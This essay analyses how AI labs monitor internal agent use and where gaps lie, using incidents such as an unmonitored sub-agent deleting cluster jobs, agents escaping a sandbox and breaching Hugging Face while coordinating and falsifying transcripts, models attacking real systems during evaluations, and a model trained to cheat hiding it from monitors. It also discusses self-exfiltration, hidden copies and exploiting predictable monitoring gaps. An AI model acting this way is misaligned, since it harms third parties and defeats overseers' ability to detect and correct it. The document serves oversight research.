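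The unsupervised prototypes at Anthropic usually had restricted tool permissions, which suggests a low weight, but the agent that deleted the cluster jobs was working near very sensitive resources, which suggests a high one. A company would have to estimate the weights from factors such as the account's permissions, how many hours an agent runs without a person watching, and whether anyone could undo the damage. It could also choose weights that make it look good. Coverage of the riskiest category alone, which is 0% in the example, is harder to manipulate because it doesn't depend on the weights.

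Unweighted coverage is still a reasonable guide if misbehaviour is no more common or harmful where monitors are absent. Anthropic made roughly this assumption in April. It accepted that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps, but thought Mythos Preview unlikely to exploit them. It therefore compared the gaps to "a fixed reduction in classifier recall", where recall is the share of bad transcripts that a monitor catches. Its evidence was that the model didn't mention the gaps when researchers asked it to guess the system's most important weaknesses.

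That is decent evidence about deliberate evasion by that model. It doesn't cover accidents, which can cluster in unmonitored places even when the model isn't trying to evade monitoring. For example, an experimental harness may lack both approval prompts and a monitor because it is new.

### Why a company might sample unevenly

Reading every call in full takes a lot of compute. Suppose each of the 200 calls in a session adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The finished conversation is 200,000 tokens long, but a monitor that reads the full prompt at every call reads about 20 million tokens, because it rereads the earlier steps each time. At a 25% rate it reads about 5 million, and at 0.2% about 40,000. Reading the finished conversation once would take only 200,000 tokens, but any warning would come after the session had ended, and the monitor would have to find the problem in a very long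 text.

Anthropic monitors all the extended-thinking outputs from its common harnesses but only a quarter of the prompts, probably because outputs are much shorter. Reading only the outputs makes monitoring somewhat less accurate. In Anthropic's tests, the output-only monitor flagged 72% of single synthetic outputs with misaligned reasoning and 96% of whole conversations from a different test set. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but a monitor should do better when it checks several outputs from a session than when it checks only one.

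People's time is even more limited. In April, the fuller monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags, and about 30 summaries a week from this monitor reached a researcher. Raising the 0.2% rate to 100% would produce about 500 times as many flags from that traffic. Most of the extra flags would go unread unless the company also hired more reviewers or built a much better filter.

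With a fixed budget, it makes sense to read the largest share of calls where the most harm is possible. Suppose a company can read 25,900 calls a week. Its agents make 100,000 calls that can change important systems, and its scripts make 900,000 calls that only return text. If it samples everything at the same rate, it reads 2.59% of each kind. If it instead reads 25% of the agents' calls and 0.1% of the scripts' calls, it still reads 2.59% overall. But if an agent's call is weighted 100 times as heavily as a script's, risk-weighted coverage rises from 2.59% to about 23%. These numbers are also invented, but this approach raises risk-weighted coverage whenever the company is right about which calls are more dangerous.

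If the company misjudges which traffic is risky, uneven sampling does worse than equal sampling. With the risk weights swapped, so that the scripts are the dangerous part, the same uneven scheme has a risk-weighted coverage of 0.13%, about a twentieth of what equal sampling would give. Companies do make this mistake. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%.

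Uneven rates also leave gaps that a model could learn about. Anthropic said in April that its after-the-fact monitoring relied "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", and it withheld details of the gaps partly to keep them out of future training data. Publishing the rates reduces that obscurity, but it also lets outsiders see which traffic gets little monitoring. The tradeoff seems worthwhile while the models show no sign of exploiting the gaps.

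Even with a very low monitoring rate, a company can discover that it has misjudged some kind of traffic. At 0.02%, a monitor would read about 2,000 out of 10 million calls. If 1% of the calls involved misconduct that the monitor could recognise, it would find about 20 examples, which is plenty to justify a higher rate. If it found none, the company could be about 95% confident that the true share was below 0.15%. That would still allow for almost 15,000 such calls among the 10 million, and one of them could delete a cluster's jobs.

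## Incidents on unmonitored or barely monitored systems

### The deleted cluster jobs

Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report explains how an agent deleted the cluster jobs. The employee, who was not covered by offline monitoring, had given an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents on the sensitive cluster. Because of old instructions, the main agent started these sub-agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the damage and shut them down.

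Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. According to ai.rud.is, the company admits it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

Commentators describe the missing record differently. thezvi writes only that the employee's use "wasn't monitored", which could mean that a complete log existed but nobody read it. ai.rud.is writes that the company didn't log the use either. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, attributes the team's uncertainty about the agent's intent to missing execution logs. Anthropic's admission fits the accounts that say there was no log. If a transcript had existed, investigators could have read it after the deletion to see what the sub-agent was trying to do. Anthropic does log most of the non-coding use that its monitors skip, so these agents left less of a record than much other unmonitored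 use.

Investigators could evidently connect the deletion with a sub-agent, perhaps through the cluster's own records or through the employee, but it is harder to work out why the sub-agent did it. It might have written the deletion command too broadly and removed other people's jobs by accident, or it might have been short of computing power and removed them on purpose to make room for its own work. The cluster would look the same afterwards either way. A careless agent mainly needs a better way to tell whose jobs are whose, but an agent that deleted them on purpose is willing to harm other people to finish its task. The sub-agent's written reasoning would probably have shown which it was.

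Anthropic had similar accidents on systems it did monitor. Mythos Preview twice deleted cluster jobs, and monitoring didn't prevent the deletions or alert anyone promptly. But it did record two exchanges, which gave investigators evidence that the deletions were mistakes.

The deletion by the unlogged sub-agent is the only publicly described incident that clearly involved an authorised employee doing ordinary work outside the monitored systems. Three other incidents took place on official company systems, where transcripts survived, and they show how much investigators can learn from those transcripts.

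### OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in a sandbox. No employee had accessed the models privately. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. Agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

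OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents getting unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Another alert on 5 July led to evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure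 to act on several warnings.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert about agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure prompted a new investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. This was nine days after the intrusion began and about eight weeks after the signs in May.

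OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning during these evaluations. It has since said that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But an alert might not have led anyone to stop the run. In June, responders received an alert, found the right evaluation and let it continue. Monitoring the agents' reasoning would still have given OpenAI another chance to act, with clearer evidence of what the agents intended.

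Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the surviving record, which included about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators could see how the agents divided the work and which agent organised much of it. They could also read the agents' reasons for taking part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

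OpenAI also used the record to identify a likely cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI then searched transcripts from the research model's training and found that the model had increasingly learned to cheat and to probe its surroundings when the expected tools didn't work, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. OpenAI could not have traced the behaviour back to training if it had kept only the July transcripts.

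METR says its data missed a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack. It also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. According to OpenAI, none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. Both claims could be true, because an unaltered log can still contain an agent's false account of what it did.

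Even this much evidence didn't settle why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators used about $400,000 in API credits, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. As Charnock and colleagues note, the investigators also couldn't query the model involved. Still, anyone with the transcripts can check either explanation against them, which isn't possible for the deleted cluster jobs.

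### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found that in six of them Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. These were official tests in environments built by an outside company, Irregular, so they did not involve an employee's private scripts or keys either. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

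The search found all three incidents within a day. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in storage for about three months. In the most serious case, Claude had obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations while they ran, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that its earlier monitoring work had "missed" evaluations. thezvi uses the episode to dispute the company's broader claim that it would notice if its models behaved very badly, since it noticed these intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The objection is fair for evaluations but weaker for the common coding tools,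 where Anthropic reads a much larger share of the traffic.

The first search also missed a set of runs with internet access, because the AI agent Anthropic had used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked them. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the runs contained a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

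Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agents' logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The result is good evidence that such intrusions were rare in the transcripts Anthropic searched. But finding four out of four is a weak test of the search, because a search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic had also already found these four by similar means, and they may be easier to spot than unknown incidents.

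The transcripts also led Anthropic to change its explanation of what its models had done. In July the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. Claude had written in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value. Researchers later tested the explanation by restarting the models from chosen points in the saved transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

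Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. It had originally recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included the company. A third model, built for internal research, had stopped by itself when it realised its target was real, which Anthropic initially found encouraging. But the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

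Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic's first explanation for the deleted cluster jobs is also an innocent one, that an agent misjudged which jobs were its own. This may well be right, but Anthropic has no transcript to check it against, and its first explanation for the intrusions turned out to be too generous even though it had complete transcripts.

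### The human-feedback platforms

The longest of the four failures took place on platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to provide training data. They worked through outside vendors on systems Anthropic had set up, so this case did not involve an employee using Claude privately either. The danger was also different, because Anthropic worried that a contractor might misuse the model to get help with a biological weapon. It had built classifiers to block such requests.

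From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms its contractors used. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

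Reviewers had no flags to follow up, and they could not have told from the lack of flags whether the contractors were behaving well or the classifiers were off. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't mention the problem because Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a place where risk could arise. No monitoring percentage in that report could have revealed the gap. Anthropic has since raised its February rating for the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

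Anthropic still had the conversations and ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the eleven months to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

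Nobody could read 133 million exchanges, so this review depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous requests. Even so, it replaced most of what the setting had destroyed. A flag is a classifier's output for a piece of text, so a company that kept the text can generate the flag later, perhaps with a better classifier. It could not reconstruct the conversations if it had kept only the flags.

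It is less clear how Anthropic discovered the setting. In the same month, an outside tip exposed the contractors who had obtained an API key through a flaw in one of these platforms. The Next Web treats the contractors' case as a separate incident and doesn't connect the tip with the classifiers.

### What the records made possible

The table compares the four cases. The delays run from the start of the activity or failure until the company understood what had happened.

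| Incident | How the company found out | Delay | Surviving record | What investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted cluster jobs | The jobs were gone | Not stated in the commentaries | No log of the agents' work | A sub-agent deleted the jobs; its reason remains a guess |
| Hugging Face intrusion | A security alert, then a comparison of stolen credentials | Nine days, or about eight weeks from the first signs | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files, with some gaps and falsified passages | The sequence of events, the organisers and a likely cause; the motive is disputed |
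| Intrusions during Anthropic's evaluations | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure; the January case turned up later | Up to three months, and about seven months for the January case | Full transcripts | What each model did, and how it behaved when researchers changed the evidence |
| Human-feedback platforms | Unclear | Eleven months | The conversations, without the classifiers' flags | No clear misuse among the conversations that a new classifier flagged |

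Anthropic had the records of its evaluations and contractor conversations for months before it found the problems in them. Transcripts that nobody reads don't speed up discovery unless something prompts a search. Another company's accident prompted the search of the evaluation records. The owners of the cluster jobs didn't need to search, because they could see that their jobs were gone.

Once a company has a reason to look, it can use old transcripts to answer questions that nobody had in mind when it stored them. Anthropic wasn't checking in January whether its evaluations could reach the real internet, but in August it was able to check this for hundreds of millions of past runs. Its first search missed a set of transcripts, and it was able to correct the search afterwards. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a much smaller failure that stored records also helped explain. Several agents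 doing safety research quietly gave up part of their task, and the automated scores stayed normal. Three days later someone wondered why progress was slow, opened the agents' shared notebook and found that one agent had recorded its decision and reasons, and that others had followed it.

A search that finds nothing is informative when the records are complete. If Anthropic finds no further intrusions among 481 million transcripts, those transcripts probably contain few or none. But knowing of no further accidents among employees whose AI use it doesn't log is very weak evidence that there were few or none, because most of those accidents would leave Anthropic nothing to find.

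Old transcripts are also useful for testing monitors. Anthropic ran its newer monitors over the transcripts of the three intrusions it had studied in depth. A monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have caught two of them but missed the one by Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. This kind of error could affect searches of old transcripts as well as live monitoring. A language model that reviews millions of transcripts may make the same mistake, and a search for explicit signs of harm may miss conduct that the agent described as harmless.

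Even a perfect record has limits. Anthropic still had the transcripts in July, but that did not help the people whose systems Claude had entered in April. Models' written reasoning also doesn't include everything that influences them, so Anthropic had to run experiments as well as read the reasoning. In a case as large as the Hugging Face intrusion, the record may also be too long for people to read.

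None of this would have mattered much for the cluster jobs. One employee's session with a few sub-agents would probably have been short enough for a person to read in full, or at least to search for the deletion and the steps before it.

### Why four cases don't give a rate

These four cases are not enough to estimate how often agents cause harm on unmonitored surfaces. Three of them happened on evaluation and contractor systems, so only one involved employees' own use. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many unlogged sessions its employees run, which would be needed to calculate a rate.

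The single case also came to light only because it did visible damage. If one in twenty accidents on unlogged systems breaks something that another person notices, one known accident would suggest about twenty in total. If nine in ten do, it would suggest only one. Both proportions are invented, and there is no good evidence for choosing between them, because the true proportion depends on accidents that nobody has seen.

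Anthropic's evaluations give a rate of about one intrusion in 23,500 runs (six in 141,006), but that rate is uncertain. Anthropic chose those runs because Claude might have reached the internet in them, and it hasn't shown that Claude could do so in every one. The January intrusion was in a set of transcripts outside that total. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. The January case has since shown that there was at least one more.

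That rate would also be a poor guide to office work. Anthropic says cybersecurity evaluations are unusually likely to produce this kind of behaviour, because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and companies run them thousands of times. An engineer's agent that repairs a data job has less reason to attack anything, but it may have access to important systems that a test sandbox lacks, so a simple mistake can do more damage.

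Companies also choose which incidents to disclose, and Anthropic has described more of its own failures than its competitors have. This makes it look worse than a company that has disclosed nothing, regardless of their actual records. Anthropic fully redacted one incident from the public version of its August report. According to The Next Web, an instance of Claude that reviewed the draft considered that incident among the most informative about how well the models are aligned. thezvi finds the published failures no worse than expected if they are most of what happened, but would be much more concerned if they were a small selection.

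Anthropic says that the gap on the human-feedback platforms points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is reasonable because the fault lasted eleven months at a company that was actively looking for risks. Unknown problems are even more likely in employees' unlogged use, where an agent could corrupt a result or delete a file without anyone noticing for a year, and there would be no transcript to explain how it happened.

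## Whether the low-risk argument survives the gaps

Anthropic has said in its risk reports that its monitoring is incomplete, but has still rated the risk from misbehaving models as small. It called the risk "very low but not negligible" in February 2026, and very low but higher than for previous models in April. In August, according to The Next Web, it raised the rating to "low". Incomplete monitoring is consistent with a small risk if something else makes up for what the monitors miss.

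The ratings concern catastrophes. In April, Anthropic was mainly worried about a model doing something that makes a later global disaster much more likely, for example by half. The deletion of the cluster jobs was far less serious, but it shows how the safeguards performed when something went wrong.

In August Anthropic broke the risk down into factors. thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the calculation, which Anthropic applies to each kind of misalignment:

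risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

thezvi accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. It does make clear that monitoring gaps matter in two ways. They increase the last factor, because nobody can stop what nobody notices. They also make the first factor harder to estimate, since much of the evidence that models rarely misbehave comes from monitored use.

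### A reconstruction of the argument

Anthropic doesn't present its case for partial monitoring as a single list. This reconstruction draws on its three reports from 2026:

1. Serious harm would take many actions, so monitors would see some of them.
2. Conduct on monitored traffic is a fair sample of conduct elsewhere.
3. Models can't reliably tell where they are unwatched, or choose to work there.
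4. Harm that begins on an unmonitored surface must still get past code review, network limits or security monitoring.
5. The most sensitive work has the best coverage.

If all five premises are true, Anthropic would probably catch or stop a model that tried to cause serious harm, even without seeing everything the model did. The table shows where each premise comes from.

| Premise | February | April | August |
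|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Many actions | Complex plans are hard to spread between sessions | A model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once | A model would make repeated attempts, many of them on monitored surfaces |
| 2. Fair sample | Earlier models showed no dangerous hidden goals in wide use | Gaps resemble a monitor that misses a fixed share of bad conduct | Severe misalignment is unlikely, partly because nobody has observed it |
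| 3. Models can't find the gaps | The model has little ability to reason without writing its reasoning down | The model doesn't name the gaps when asked to guess them | Models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" |
| 4. Later barriers | Code review and security monitoring | Controls on code, networks and model weights | The same kinds of control |
| 5. Sensitive work is best covered | Automated review focuses on Claude Code | Monitors read far more from common agent harnesses than from other traffic | The company first deployed Model 2 where controls were better |

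Anthropic never states premise 5 outright, but the argument depends on something like it, because a small gap in coverage can account for a large share of the danger.

### When one action is enough

Premise 1 is true of some kinds of harm. A model that wanted to hold back safety research by working badly would have to do so constantly, because researchers check and repeat important results. Other kinds of harm need far fewer steps. In April Anthropic considered six, and rated each safeguard as a weak or moderate source of reassurance:

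| Kind of harm | What it would take, according to Anthropic | Rating of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work across safety research | Very frequent small failures | Weak |
| Undermining chosen safety projects | A small number of well-chosen actions | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models | Considerable strategy, many attempts, or both | Moderate |
| Poisoning a later model's training data | More data than one session can produce | Weak |
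| Copying itself to an outside server | A few very suspicious steps, then long and difficult work | Weak |
| Running a hidden copy inside the company | One successful launch, then sustained effort | Weak |

Anthropic therefore relied only weakly on monitoring for four of the six kinds. It relied more on the model being unlikely to try, which it rated as moderate reassurance for every kind except the hidden copy. Anthropic thought a model might plausibly launch a hidden copy just to get around a permission or a rate limit.

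The hidden copy is also the hardest case for premise 1. Anthropic conceded that even one successful launch could have serious consequences. On an unmonitored surface, the only sign of the launch may be a single command that no monitor checks. Anthropic (2025) had already acknowledged the general problem in its pilot report, which found strong evidence against harms that need long, reliable and stealthy work but weaker evidence against harm from one-off actions.

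Anthropic replies that, once launched, the copy still needs expensive computing power that other people want, and staff could notice the missing capacity. It also has to avoid safeguards that the company adds later. Anthropic also argues that a model that escaped to an outside server would have little potential to cause major harm compared with most of the other routes, even if it secured computing power and kept itself running. thezvi rejects this for Model 2 and sees no reason to assume that its escape would be anything but quite bad.

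The reply works for harm that takes weeks to build up, but not if the first step can't be undone. Anthropic itself notes that weights on an outside server would give thieves another place to steal them from, even if the escaped model never did anything useful.

It is less clear whether today's models could pick one good moment to act. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model receives a harmful side task and must complete it without a monitor detecting it. When researchers told Mythos Preview to attempt only what it was confident it could do, it attempted a single task and succeeded undetected about 35% of the time. But the same instruction made it less successful on another benchmark, so the SHADE-Arena result may be a coincidence.

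Another test asked models to take a harmless action at a specified low rate, a skill a model could use to misbehave too rarely for anyone to notice. Mythos Preview was worse at this than the older Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* warns that a model has an incentive to fail a similar test. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that models tended to second-guess their method whenever it required them to act. This looks more like a real limitation than deliberate failure, but a test that a model would benefit from failing cannot settle which it is.

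thezvi has a further objection to premise 1. Monitors already find a good deal of misbehaviour that Anthropic tolerates, such as reckless shortcuts. Catching one of a model's several attempts at something worse helps only if someone recognises that it is different.

### Monitored work as a sample

Premise 2 matters because Anthropic uses its monitored traffic to estimate how models behave in general. In April its monitors found Mythos Preview being dishonest about its rule-breaking, or trying to make it harder to notice, in fewer than two completions per million. That low rate is more reassuring about similar sessions than about a session with a new harness, broader access and nobody present.

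Anthropic accepted part of this objection. It wrote that most of the remaining risk of undetected bad tendencies came from changes in how staff used the model, such as heavy use of "some as-yet-unused internal scaffold". Employees who build experimental harnesses create this kind of change, often before anyone has attached a monitor.

In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to start putting bugs in code only after several sessions with the same external memory file. The company's alignment audit, a set of tests meant to expose bad tendencies before release, didn't detect the problem, but its monitors caught the harmful behaviour. Anthropic pointed out that such a model would do no harm under the company's current working practices, but might if staff adopted a new tool that triggered the behaviour. If that tool also lacked a monitor, neither the audit nor the monitors would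 catch the problem.

There is also evidence that models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside Mythos Preview associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved modestly more in some ways, particularly by following harmful standing instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. In one research evaluation, the model had several submissions with unfairly high scores and chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious.

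Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue rewards by cheating. According to thezvi, the trained model cheated significantly less when researchers described the exercise as a test for cheating, while the same model before this training showed no significant change. When researchers said they would check for cheating, the trained model often tried to hide it or override the monitor. The result shows that training which rewards cheating can also teach a model to adjust its behavior to what it is told about testing or monitoring. It doesn't show that Anthropic's ordinary models act this way, because Anthropic deliberately made this one behave badly.

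Anthropic has a good answer to concerns about test awareness. Its main evidence comes from staff's real work with the model, where there is no test to detect. This largely protects the evidence about ordinary coding. But the sample of real work comes from monitored surfaces, so this answer doesn't make the evidence representative of unmonitored ones.

### Whether models know where they are unwatched

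Recognising a test is different from recognising a gap in monitoring. Offline monitoring runs afterwards on other machines, so monitored and unmonitored sessions may look the same to the agent. Agents can also be badly wrong about who is watching. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified transcripts to fool a scorer that was not reading them.

The tests also suggest that models are still bad at hiding what they do. On SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview completed the side task unnoticed in about 3.8% of transcripts with long written reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic considered the change notable but the rate low. In METR's three-week test of the offline monitoring, the monitor caught 14 of 15 attacks that models had written, some of them with hints about the best known strategy. It almost never caught that strategy when a person carried it out.

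In its test, METR found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic. Anthropic already knew that some agent traffic did not reach its monitors, and it said none of the new weaknesses was as severe as the ones it knew about. thezvi at first found this comforting, then realised it meant the known weaknesses were worse.

Anthropic also admitted that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring. When researchers asked, the models didn't name these weaknesses or the predictable gaps in coverage. That is useful evidence if the models are honest, but if a model wanted to keep the gaps open, its answers would show only what it was willing to say. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports a similar caution in the August document, where Anthropic said that models may understand how it oversees them better than its researchers believe. If so, there is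 less reason to be confident that they can't exploit the gaps.

Much of the evidence that models can't hide things also relies on their private written reasoning, and a training error made that reasoning less trustworthy. Rewards in training are not supposed to depend on this reasoning, because a model might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. Anthropic found that they accidentally did in an estimated 5.1% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. According to thezvi, Anthropic believes this substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning.

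Premise 3 still seems more likely than not to be true of the models in these reports, at least if it means that they can't reliably exploit the gaps. But it offers less protection than it appears to, because an agent doesn't have to find an unmonitored surface if an employee starts it on one, as happened with the deleted cluster jobs. Nothing suggests that those agents detected the lack of monitoring or acted on it.

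thezvi would address the predictable gaps by giving every output some small random chance of review, however harmless it looks. This would also make premise 3 less important, since a model that knew the rules perfectly would still have nowhere entirely safe to act. It wouldn't help on a surface that sends nothing to the monitors.

### Barriers beyond the monitors

A weakness that an agent plants in code does little damage until the code enters a shared codebase. People and a Claude model review the code there regardless of where the agent wrote it, so premise 4 offers real protection here. Stealing a model's weights means moving terabytes of data, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. In a security effort that began in April, Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

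These barriers protect shared code and the route to the outside world. An agent that falsifies an experiment's results on a research cluster may never encounter them. Research code is merged into the main codebase less consistently than infrastructure code, and the damage may be done once someone believes the false results.

Anthropic replies that people still check the work. It thought deliberately poor work by Mythos Preview was unlikely to lead staff to a fundamentally wrong conclusion about any project that was at least one person's main priority. It also expected this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people trust them more.

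Security controls are also designed to stop particular kinds of attackers. The standard Anthropic used in April to protect its model weights was designed to stop most attackers who don't work for a government, and unsophisticated insiders. It did not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An agent working under such a person's login may have the same access. It would still face obstacles such as needing a second employee's approval, but Anthropic did not claim that the standard could stop an insider with that access.

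The barriers therefore protect much less against an agent that starts out close to whatever it could damage than against one that starts far away.

### Coverage of the most sensitive work

Premise 5 has some support. In April Anthropic used a sandbox or a blocking classifier for its most autonomous agents, and reviewed security-relevant code more consistently than early research code. According to thezvi, Anthropic also held a formal review before using Model 2 internally, and at first deployed the model only where controls were better.

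The deleted cluster jobs are a direct counterexample, because the agents were working near very sensitive resources with neither monitoring nor permission checks. Most sensitive work may still be covered very well, and one incident can't show that its coverage is worse on average. But good average coverage isn't enough for the argument, because one unmonitored agent with sufficient access could do the harm the rating concerns. Anthropic's statement that monitoring still missed some use on such clusters is stronger evidence than the incident, because it describes an ongoing gap.

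Anthropic could reply that the incident was an honest mistake, and that its April risk assessment excluded such mistakes. The February version included innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations. thezvi cites Nate Soares, a critic of AI companies' safety plans, who observed that an AI can do harm by starting sub-agents carelessly, even if it isn't misaligned under Anthropic's definition. A rating that leaves out such accidents may be correct about deliberate harm and still be of little use in judging the danger of giving careless agents broad access.

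The exclusion doesn't resolve the problem with premise 5, which is about monitoring coverage, because that coverage was missing whatever the agent intended. The missing monitoring record also makes it harder to tell whether the incident should be excluded from the risk assessment.

A better reply is that by the end of August Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal agent use, so Premise 5, which was false in July, may be closer to true now. We still can't conclude that it is true, because the remaining unmonitored use could be harmless scripts or could include the clusters with the most sensitive resources.

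### Random gaps and concentrated gaps

The argument's strength depends heavily on where the gaps are. Suppose monitors miss 10% of sessions and catch everything harmful in the other 90%, and a model makes ten harmful attempts. If each attempt falls in a random session, the chance that all ten go unseen is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten come from one employee's harness, whose sessions are either all monitored or all unmonitored, the chance is one in ten.

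Even if a model decides independently at each opportunity whether to attack, as Anthropic assumed, its attempts could still be concentrated in one place. Unusual instructions in one harness might provoke the same bad behaviour every time that harness runs, and whatever makes the harness unusual may also be why it has no monitor.

| Premise | If the gaps are random | If the gaps are where access is greatest |
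|---|---|---|
| 1. Many actions | Holds for slow harm, and fails for a single decisive action that lands in a gap | Fails if all the actions can take place inside the gap |
| 2. Fair sample | Holds | Fails, because the sample leaves out the most dangerous opportunities |
| 3. Models can't find the gaps | Holds if models can't detect which sessions are monitored | May hold, but doesn't help when an employee starts the agent there |
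| 4. Later barriers | Holds as far as the barriers work | Weaker, because the agent may start inside some of them |
| 5. Sensitive work is best covered | False, since all work is equally covered, but the argument can do without it | False, and the argument needs it |

Most of the low-risk argument would survive if the gaps in monitoring were random. If they were concentrated, little of it would remain except the later barriers, and the low rating would depend mainly on the claims that the models are rarely inclined to cause serious harm and are not yet good enough at it to succeed.

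The published evidence doesn't establish whether Anthropic's monitoring gaps are closer to random or to being concentrated in dangerous places. The common coding tools have powerful access and are well monitored, which counts against a simple concentration. But the sensitive clusters, the exemptions for staff who handle user data and the experimental harnesses suggest that the gaps aren't random.

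### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined what agents inside AI companies could do if they turned against their developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR tested internal models, with access to their raw reasoning, and reviewed private information about how each company controlled its agents. Each company received its own private report, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. The companies could decide which private evidence METR published but had no editorial control over its conclusions.

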